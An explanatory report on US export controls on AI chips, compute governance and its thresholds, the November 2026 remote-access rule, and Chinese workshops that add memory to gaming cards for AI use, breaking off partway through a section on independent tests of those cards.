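# Getting around restrictions on AI chips: export controls, community workarounds and the limits of compute governance

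## What are high-end AI chips, and why do governments restrict them?

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), used to train and run AI models. It does thousands of multiplications and additions at once, and these make up nearly all the computation in a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. The leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

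The United States has required licenses for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has since tightened, loosened and retightened the rules. Most of the world's compute (the amount of calculation available or used) is in the United States. Customs-based estimates on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page put about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 there and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself.

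### Speed, memory and interconnect

The most quoted figure for a chip is its speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the industry's standard for comparison, peaks at about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed, so a speed is hard to interpret without the bit length. The US export rules account for this by multiplying the two.

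FLOP, without "per second", measures the total computation in a job. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs to the government at a level of 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take 20,000 H100s a little over three months if they averaged 30% of peak speed, a common assumption. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the 2025 price of an H100 or its successor, the H200, at $22,000 to $30,000, so the chips alone would cost around half a billion dollars.

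A GPU's onboard memory limits how large a model it can hold. A model is made up of numbers called parameters, which the chip must read as it calculates. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's H100 and 180 for its newer B200, so the parameters would nearly fill nine H100s or four B200s, leaving little room for the calculations themselves. Memory speed also matters, especially when a model writes text, because the chip reads parameters from memory again for each new fragment of a word. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second and the B200 reads 8.

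Interconnect refers to the links that carry data between chips working on the same task. A manufacturer can change it without changing a chip's arithmetic performance. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both speed and interconnect, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but slower links. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the ChinaTalk newsletter's attempt to count the country's compute, recounts that BIS restricted those chips too a year later.

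To count different chips together, analysts convert each one to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. The figures below are based on the conversions from ChinaTalk and from You and colleagues.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | Flagship before the first controls |
| Nvidia H800 | 1.0 | China version of the H100, slower interconnect |
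| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | Later China version, slow arithmetic but fast memory |
| Nvidia H200 | about 1 | H100 arithmetic with 141 gigabytes of memory |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2.5 | Newer Blackwell generation |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | China's leading domestic design |

Totals in H100-equivalents show fairly well who can train large models, but they are a poor guide to who can run them. An H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably the better chip for serving a finished model to users, because of its memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that includes memory and communication between chips, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute alone had grown 2.6-fold.

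### Training a model and running one

Training produces the parameters. The chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust every parameter so that the model would have predicted that text a little better, make the adjustment and repeat with the next batch. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a question or write some code. One training run takes vastly more computation than one answer, but popular services produce billions of answers, so most AI compute now goes to inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

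The two jobs place very different demands on the links between chips. In the simplest way of splitting a training run across sites, each site holds a copy of the model, processes part of the batch, and calculates a gradient, which is a set of proposed adjustments to the model. The sites then exchange gradients and update their copies before any of them starts the next step, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes. Inside a data center, chips exchange data several times a second.

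Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a large model over home internet connections. A model like DeepSeek v3 trains on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. Each update requires a participant to send and receive a 32-bit adjustment for all 671 billion parameters, a total of 43 trillion bits. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, one update takes about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

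Even at 100 gigabits per second, the same traffic over a single link would take seven minutes per update and more than three years in total. Data centers avoid this by spreading the traffic over thousands of fast links at once, but this approach also has limits, because more chips in a run mean more data to move every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology a three-month run stops being efficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Volunteer projects have found ways to cut the traffic sharply, with some loss of quality. But developers still ordinarily train frontier models on a very large number of chips placed close together, whereas a copy of the finished model can run on a server or two, and a small model on a gaming card.

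### The case for governing compute

That difference underlies compute governance, the attempt to oversee or limit AI development by regulating the hardware it needs. Tim Hwang wrote about the idea in 2018, but later writers cite the version that Sastry and colleagues published in 2024. The nineteen researchers came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They start by comparing the four things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. A government that wants to influence the outcome has to control at least one of these.

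They argue that compute is the easiest input to control. It is detectable, since a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and one estimate they cite found only about 140 data centers in the world in 2023 with a capacity above 100 megawatts. Compute is also excludable, because whoever has the chip can disconnect a user, and one person's use of it blocks another's. Algorithms are much harder to restrict. The US government tried to limit access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also easier to measure than talent, because one can count chips and look up their specifications.

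A government with influence over a few companies can affect the whole world's supply of high-end AI chips. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

Governments could regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the hardware, as they do in most industries. Sastry and colleagues expect regulation of use as well, but think it inadequate for the worst risks. Running a copy of a model takes little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and anyone can pass on a model's parameters once a developer has published them or a thief has stolen them. Training is easier for regulators to see because it happens on a large scale.

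The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and nothing else on more than one. Those ratings are judgments, and some are now dated. Chips are easier to count than what people do with them is to measure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that compute rules in the EU and the United States have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Ansari also thinks the period in which a few firms control production is ending. Huawei, which builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, already accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Sastry and colleagues anticipated much of this. The weaknesses they list include better algorithms that need less hardware, small specialized models that are dangerous despite their size, and the incentive that any control creates to evade it or build a substitute.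 They also worry about privacy and about giving too much power to whoever allocates the chips.

### Denying a rival, or overseeing everyone

Governments pull this lever for two reasons that often get mixed up.

One reason governments restrict these chips is to hold back a rival state. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the purpose as restricting China's ability to obtain technologies "to modernize its military capabilities". The stated target has since broadened. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), a rule that BIS issued in November 2026 aims to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips at all. BIS (2026) presents that rule as bringing remote use of chips into line with the controls on shipping them, and describes its mission as serving security, economic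 objectives and US technology leadership. The military and economic aims are hard to separate in practice because the same chips, and often the same models, serve both.

The other reason is to monitor dangerous AI development everywhere, including at home. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The 2023 US executive order had a similar purpose, with a higher threshold of 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some researchers propose going further, through treaties with inspections modeled on nuclear safeguards.

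The first purpose concerns who controls a chip and leaves American companies free to train whatever they like, while the second concerns what is trained, regardless of the company's nationality. The same event can therefore be a failure for the first purpose and a minor matter for the second. Smuggling a thousand H100s into China breaches the export rules as soon as the chips arrive, but at 30% of peak speed they would need over five years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

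The two purposes can also conflict. Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and a second supply chain outside American influence would weaken any later attempt at worldwide oversight. Sastry and colleagues report this worry and the usual reply, that China was seeking independence in chips long before October 2022. The reply is historically correct, but it doesn't settle how much the controls have added to that effort.

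### The community, and what stands in its way

The law mainly targets large buyers, but the same hardware shortage affects a much looser group: hobbyists who run models on their own computers, repair shops that fix and sometimes rebuild graphics cards, small resellers, and open-source developers whose software gets more out of modest machines. The hobbyists depend on open weights, which are trained parameters that a developer has published for anyone to download. This group also includes volunteer networks that pool their members' hardware to train models over the internet, such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis Research and Templar. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes software for "a permissionless distributed system with unreliable nodes", meaning roughly that anyone may join and any machine may drop out.

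For most of these people, the obstacle is price rather than export law. Someone in Ohio who wants to run a large model at home can legally buy an H100 if they can afford it. Larger systems cost even more, with a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs selling for roughly $2.6 million to $3.5 million. Manufacturing cost explains only part of these prices. You and colleagues estimate that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive at the time spoke of a price of $30,000 to $40,000.

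Gaming cards are the cheaper alternative, but Nvidia limits them by deciding how much memory they have, whether they include fast links to other cards, and what its software permits. They can do much of the arithmetic, but they have far less memory than data-center chips and lack their fast interconnect. The export controls largely left gaming chips alone to spare ordinary buyers, and Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that these chips might become powerful enough to serve the purposes the controls were meant to prevent.

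The restrictions depend on the chip, its destination and who owns the company receiving it. A subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs a license wherever it operates (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Since November 19, 2026, the license requirement has also covered most chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and chips for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

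### What is lawful and what is not

The export rules allow people to run an open-weight model on their own card. They also allow people to repair the card, add memory to it, sell it second-hand to a domestic buyer, write more efficient software, or lend the card to a volunteer training project, provided that no restricted chip or service goes to a prohibited user. Overriding a manufacturer's product limit may void the warranty or breach a software license, but that is a private dispute with the manufacturer, not an export offense.

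Sending a restricted chip to China without the required license is illegal, whether it goes directly, through a third country or under a false customs declaration. BIS reviews license applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Renting chips to Chinese companies was largely legal until the November 2026 rule, and a data center that does so on a significant scale now has to check whether it needs a license.

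In less clear-cut cases, legality often depends on what a person knows. A reseller can legally sell a used H100 to a local company, but breaks US law if they know the company will ship it to Shenzhen without a license. The same rules forbid servicing a chip that one knows was exported illegally. A repair shop in China that fixes a smuggled H100 may therefore violate US law without breaking Chinese law, and BIS has little ability to enforce the rules against it.

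## What do the rules restrict as of December 2026?

BIS decides which chips need an export license mostly by their computing power, so its rules cover new products without naming them. An exporter calculates two figures from a chip's specifications and compares them with limits on the US control list. Whether the exporter needs a license then depends on where the chip is going, where the buyer's parent company is headquartered and, since November 2026, who will use the chip remotely.

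### How BIS measures a chip

BIS settled on the present measures in its October 2023 rule. Total processing performance (TPP) is a speed score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest score. Nvidia often advertises doubled speeds that rely on skipping zeros in the data, but these don't count toward the score.

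An H100 performs 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern transistor designs. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 19.4. BIS added this test because a buyer could otherwise combine many small data-center chips, each below the TPP limit, to get the same computing power as a restricted chip.

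The main category of restricted chips covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A less strict category covers data-center chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. An exception lets some sales in this second category go ahead after advance notice to BIS.

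A chip not designed or marketed for data centers, such as a gaming card, is outside both categories if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. The results below use Nvidia's published speeds and chip sizes.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Status for China under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | License |
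| L4 (small data-center card) | 242 | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | License, because of density |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below every limit |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | License, or advance notice to BIS |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | 588 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | Unrestricted as a gaming card |

The RTX 4090 exceeds the gaming limit by about 10%. BIS created an exception that allows exporters to send such cards to China if they notify the agency first and it doesn't object, but Nvidia stopped selling the card there. At the end of 2023, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D, which uses the same chip with 11% fewer cores enabled and scores 2% below the limit.

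If Nvidia had marketed the 4090D for data centers, its density of 7.7 would have put it in the main restricted category. Its legal status therefore depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, even if a buyer fills a server with these cards. The formulas also leave out memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory while keeping it just under the limits of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density.

### From the first controls to the H20 reversals

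The October 2022 rules used almost the same speed score, with the same limit of 4,800, but restricted only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A800 stayed legal because its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, as did the RTX 4090, because gaming cards of its generation have no fast links. BIS dropped the link speed condition in 2023, which restricted the RTX 4090 as a side effect.

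The 2023 rule also applied outside China. It required licenses for exports to several dozen more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, from which chips might be re-exported. And it covered companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. China is the one that matters for AI chips, so "Chinese companies" below means all companies in this group.

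The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. The rule would have extended licensing requirements worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies at the top and arms-embargoed countries at the bottom. Each country in the middle tier would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. These countries could have doubled their quotas through an agreement with the US government. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also put the parameters of certain advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and no part of the quota system took effect.

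The H20 had meanwhile become Nvidia's main product for China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a license, as did any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. By July officials had assured Nvidia that they would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. The H20's score didn't change during this time, so designing a chip to fit the published limits evidently doesn't guarantee that a company can sell it, because BIS can restrict a product by letter without rewriting the rule.

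### H200-class chips since January 2026

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, which is more than three times the main limit. Until 2026, applications to sell it to China faced a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant refusal. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. On January 15, 2026, BIS issued a rule that moved these applications to case-by-case review. Case-by-case review applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

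Those limits are just above AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900 and reads memory at 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, which is roughly two and a half times as fast as the H100, far exceeds them. The bandwidth limit also adds memory to the published criteria, which previously omitted it and so allowed the H20.

An applicant has to meet many conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and sales to China must not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. The total computing power of a product shipped to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. For example, if the company has shipped a million H200s to US customers for domestic use, it can ship at most 500,000 to China.

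A US laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test samples from every shipment, on American soil, to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they must travel to China through the United States. The detour is also meant to raise revenue, because a 25% tariff introduced in the same week applies to the chips when they enter the United States.

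Other conditions concern who uses the chips afterward. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep out military and intelligence users, and the application must list the buyer's remote users in China and seven other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips must not transfer models trained on them to anyone the license doesn't cover. These conditions are much harder to check than a chip's speed. An American laboratory can measure bandwidth before the chips are shipped, but the screening happens in a data center in China, and BIS depends on information from the buyer.

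### Chinese companies outside China

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it left some doubt about older requirements that the rule had absorbed. The license requirement for Chinese companies operating abroad dated from November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it into the same paragraph as the worldwide license requirement that BIS was no longer enforcing. Exporters asked whether they could sell to, for example, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, said that such sales required a license and had required one all along. It also said that legitimate data-center operators could keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice.

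The January relaxation doesn't apply to these subsidiaries, because it covers only shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s in Shanghai therefore gets a case-by-case review, but it still faces a presumption of denial if it wants them in Kuala Lumpur.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The administration released the next BIS rule on November 16, as Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping and after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Rhodium Group, a research firm, calls the rule BIS's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote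 access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that this had never happened with a BIS rule before. The text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

Exporters now need a license to send restricted chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason as a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which a legally sold chip ends up with a buyer or in a country for which it was not licensed. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

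Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption covers only this country-based requirement, so the separate control on Chinese customers still applies to the American company.

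**Remote access.** That control changes BIS's earlier position that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS reached that conclusion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company in Shanghai could therefore rent chips in Singapore that nobody could legally ship to it.

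The new rule keeps much of the old reasoning and applies the license requirement to the chip. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a restricted chip needs a license if they know that a data center will use it to give a Chinese company access to a "significant" volume of compute. This applies to data centers in any country outside the United States, including friendly ones. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

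Chips that are already installed can also fall under the rule, because export law treats a change in a chip's use as a transfer even if the chip doesn't move. An operator that bought GPUs to serve European customers and later rents them to a Chinese one may then need a license, and Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. The usual allowance for foreign products with only a little American content doesn't apply.

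Data centers that were serving Chinese companies above the limit before November 19 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS will review applications case by case. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. The exemption could matter a good deal to companies such as ByteDance. However, a GPU that ranks videos can also train a language model, so an operator would have to know which its tenant is doing.

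### How much compute is "significant"?

The limit is 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips involved. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit equals 758 H100s. Perkins Coie's equivalence for the Diffusion Rule implies about 15,800 per GPU, which gives nearly the same answer, so about 760 H100s is a safe conversion. The limit also equals around 300 of the newer B200s, or a little over four racks of 72. At 2025 prices, 760 H100s would cost between $17 million and $23 million.

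This is small compared with the 20,000 H100s that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need for three months. But a Chinese company could stay just within the limit and still train a model that would have been among the best open ones at the end of 2024. DeepSeek reported that training v3, one of those models, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same job would take about five months on 758 of them. Keeping up with the leaders in 2026 on such a cluster would be far harder.

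The rule adds together compute from one data center or from "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work among themselves as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether these are linked. It also names the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key subjects for public comments, which BIS accepts until January 19, 2027. If BIS reads "linked" narrowly, compute from unrelated sites would never add up to 12 million under the rule, however much of it one customer used.

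The rules leave a larger gap inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data center there and use it from abroad. BIS controls exports, and the chips in such a data center are never exported.

### Chip factories, penalties and early reactions

The November rule also tightens supervision of factories that make chips designed by other companies. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already treated an advanced chip as a restricted data-center chip unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. Manufacturers now have fewer ways to show this if the designer or its parent company is in a country for which a license is required. The aim is to stop Chinese designers from ordering AI chips from foreign factories through intermediaries. The November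 rule also deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters.

BIS threatens import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export system for countries that tolerate evasion. It can also put companies on the Entity List, which bars them from receiving US technology without a license. Rhodium Group reports that Commerce added seven Southeast Asian firms to that list on November 23, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

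The governments concerned have been cautious in public. Singapore said it was studying the details of the US rules (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, told operators to comply (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia had told the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They add that some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans to related projects. If these reports are right, the rule has already stopped sales that it would allow with a license. It is too early to tell how many licenses BIS will grant, or how quickly.

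The rule also contains statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these statements significant but contestable. The question matters a lot to operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, because BIS can penalize past violations.

### China's own limits on American chips

Beijing also discourages Chinese companies from buying American AI chips, so an American license doesn't guarantee a sale. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington reopened H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centers would have to use domestic AI chips, and that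 those in early construction would have to remove any foreign ones.

The H200 met similar resistance. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let it in, and later that month that Beijing had approved some purchases. Most of this policy is in unpublished instructions, so outsiders rely on press reports and can't say exactly what is in force, though its direction is clearer. In December 2026, Rhodium Group still described Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant.

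Not everyone in China wants this, because companies that must compete with American models have good reason to prefer Nvidia's hardware and software. The government has also allowed exceptions when domestic supply fell short. The instructions mostly bind firms that buy openly and depend on official goodwill. They also make it difficult to attribute a fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales to US controls, because both governments have been limiting those sales.

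### Laws that count training compute

The export rules govern hardware before anyone trains a model with it. Laws in the EU and California instead place duties on a developer when the total number of operations used to train a model exceeds a threshold, whether the chips were American or Chinese, bought or rented.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a planned training run will pass it. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it does pose such a risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to impose fines since August 2026. They cover any company that offers its model in the EU, so a Chinese developer using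 Huawei chips has the same obligations as an American one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they apply it to new models. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Neither law requires developers to get permission to train a model.

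One kind of rule uses TPP, which measures how fast chips can work, and the other uses FLOP, which measures how much work they do, so comparing the two requires knowing how long the chips run. Chips totaling 12 million TPP can perform 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 30% of that speed, they would need about eight and a half months to reach the EU's threshold and about seven years to reach California's. DeepSeek v3 was trained with around 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

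A company that rents 2,000 H100s abroad only to run models that answer users' questions adds nothing to any model's training total, so it triggers no duty under either compute threshold. But if the company is Chinese, the data center needs a US license.

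## Can modified gaming cards replace restricted AI chips?

A gaming card with extra memory can replace a restricted AI chip for running many models and for adapting them to new tasks. It can't replace one for training a large model, mainly because data moves too slowly between cards. Chinese workshops have rebuilt gaming cards for AI since late 2023, and their customers have included cloud companies, small laboratories and hobbyists abroad.

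### From gaming PC to server

The first conversions changed the card's shape but not its capabilities. In November 2023, a month after BIS restricted the RTX 4090, a visitor to a Chinese factory wrote on a Baidu forum that workers were moving the GPU and memory chips from finished gaming cards to more compact boards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*.

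A gaming 4090 can take up four slots because of its cooler, which blows much of the heat into the case. The rebuilt card takes up two slots and has a single fan that blows hot air out of the back, so a server can hold four or more side by side. The factory had reportedly received its cards before the ban, in which case nobody had broken export law. It sold the leftover boards and coolers second-hand, sometimes for less than $50.

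One factory took apart about 1,000 cards that November and 4,000 in December, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The main customers were public enterprises and small AI labs that hadn't stockpiled data-center chips before the rules tightened. By the speed score in the US rules, 4,000 RTX 4090s equal about 1,300 H100s, which is a lot for one factory in one month. The card counts come from factory managers, and nobody seems to have checked them.

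### Why the memory can be doubled

Nvidia uses the same GPU design in the RTX 4090 and in the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The 4090, a gaming card, has only 24 gigabytes, in twelve chips on one side of the board. Professional cards often carry memory on both sides, with two chips sharing each connection to the GPU. The GPU in a 4090 can therefore handle twice the memory Nvidia gives it, but the card's board and built-in software prevent this, so the workshops replace the board and alter the software.

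Tom's Hardware traces the idea to repair technicians, who had learned to salvage cards with faulty memory by making them run with less. This produced unusual cards, such as an RTX 3090 with 20 gigabytes rather than 24. Others then worked out that a similar change could add memory.

The profit was attractive. Tom's Hardware estimated that the conversion cost about $430 on top of the original card. A finished 48-gigabyte card sold for around $3,320 in China, compared with about $7,000 for an RTX 6000 Ada. The workshops have since applied the method to other models. Niederste-Berg reported in *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080* that by August 2026 Chinese sellers were offering large numbers of RTX 4080s with 32 gigabytes of memory.

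Cloud companies were among the early customers. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* describes them renting out RTX 4080 Supers expanded from 16 to 32 gigabytes and 48-gigabyte RTX 4090Ds, the slower Chinese version of the 4090. It lists the 4080 Super at $0.03 an hour. That looks like a promotion or a mistake, since a card rented all year at that rate would bring in about $260, hardly more than its electricity would cost.

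Supply soon exceeded demand. In April 2025, many Chinese data centers were using under 20% of their capacity but needed to use 70 to 75% to make a profit. Some refurbished their 48-gigabyte 4090Ds and sold them as new for $2,735 to $5,470, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*. Recovering the investment by renting the cards out would have taken three to five years.

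### What fits in 48 gigabytes

The memory that a model's parameters take up is their number times the bits used for each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits. Users often compress them to 4, at some cost in accuracy, and a model with 70 billion parameters then needs

70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 gigabytes.

That is too much for an ordinary 4090 but fits easily on a modified one. Training needs far more memory. A common method uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that help set the size of each adjustment. Dividing 48 gigabytes by 16 bytes gives a limit of 3 billion parameters.

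| Parameters | Running at 4 bits | Running at 16 bits | Training at 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 6 GB | 48 GB |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 GB | 128 GB |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | 64 GB | 512 GB |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek v3) | 336 GB | 1,342 GB | 10,736 GB |

These figures are minimums. A typical 4-bit file for a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 38.9 gigabytes, according to Hardware Corner's *First Teardown*, because it also stores the scaling factors that turn the short numbers back into usable ones. That leaves about 9 gigabytes for the model's working memory of the conversation. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of this size from Meta, uses about a third of a megabyte per token, so about 27,000 tokens fit. The model can handle 130,000, so someone who wants to give it a whole book needs a second card or further compression.

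Larger models have to be split across several cards, which works well for running them. Home users usually give each card a consecutive group of layers, the processing steps that make up a model. Each card then passes only its result to the next, about 16 kilobytes per token for a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes microseconds even over a slow connection. Eight modified cards have 384 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for DeepSeek v3 at 4 bits. At the March 2025 price of $3,400 each, they would cost about $27,000, roughly the price of one of the five H100s needed for the same job.

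A single card can also handle fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular style or subject. A popular shortcut freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. If a user adds 200 million parameters to a 70-billion-parameter model, the new ones take up 3.2 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and the compressed frozen model takes up about 39. That leaves around 6 gigabytes for the intermediate results of the calculation, which is tight but feasible with short texts.

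### What independent tests found

*Testing the 4090 48GB* is the most informative public test. Its pseudonymous author, main-horse, had temporary remote access to a server with seven modified cards and wanted to know whether the memory was real and whether the conversion had slowed the GPU. When main-horse copied more than 24 gigabytes onto a card and back, the data was intact. The cards also worked with Nvidia's standard drivers, the software that connects a GPU to the operating system.

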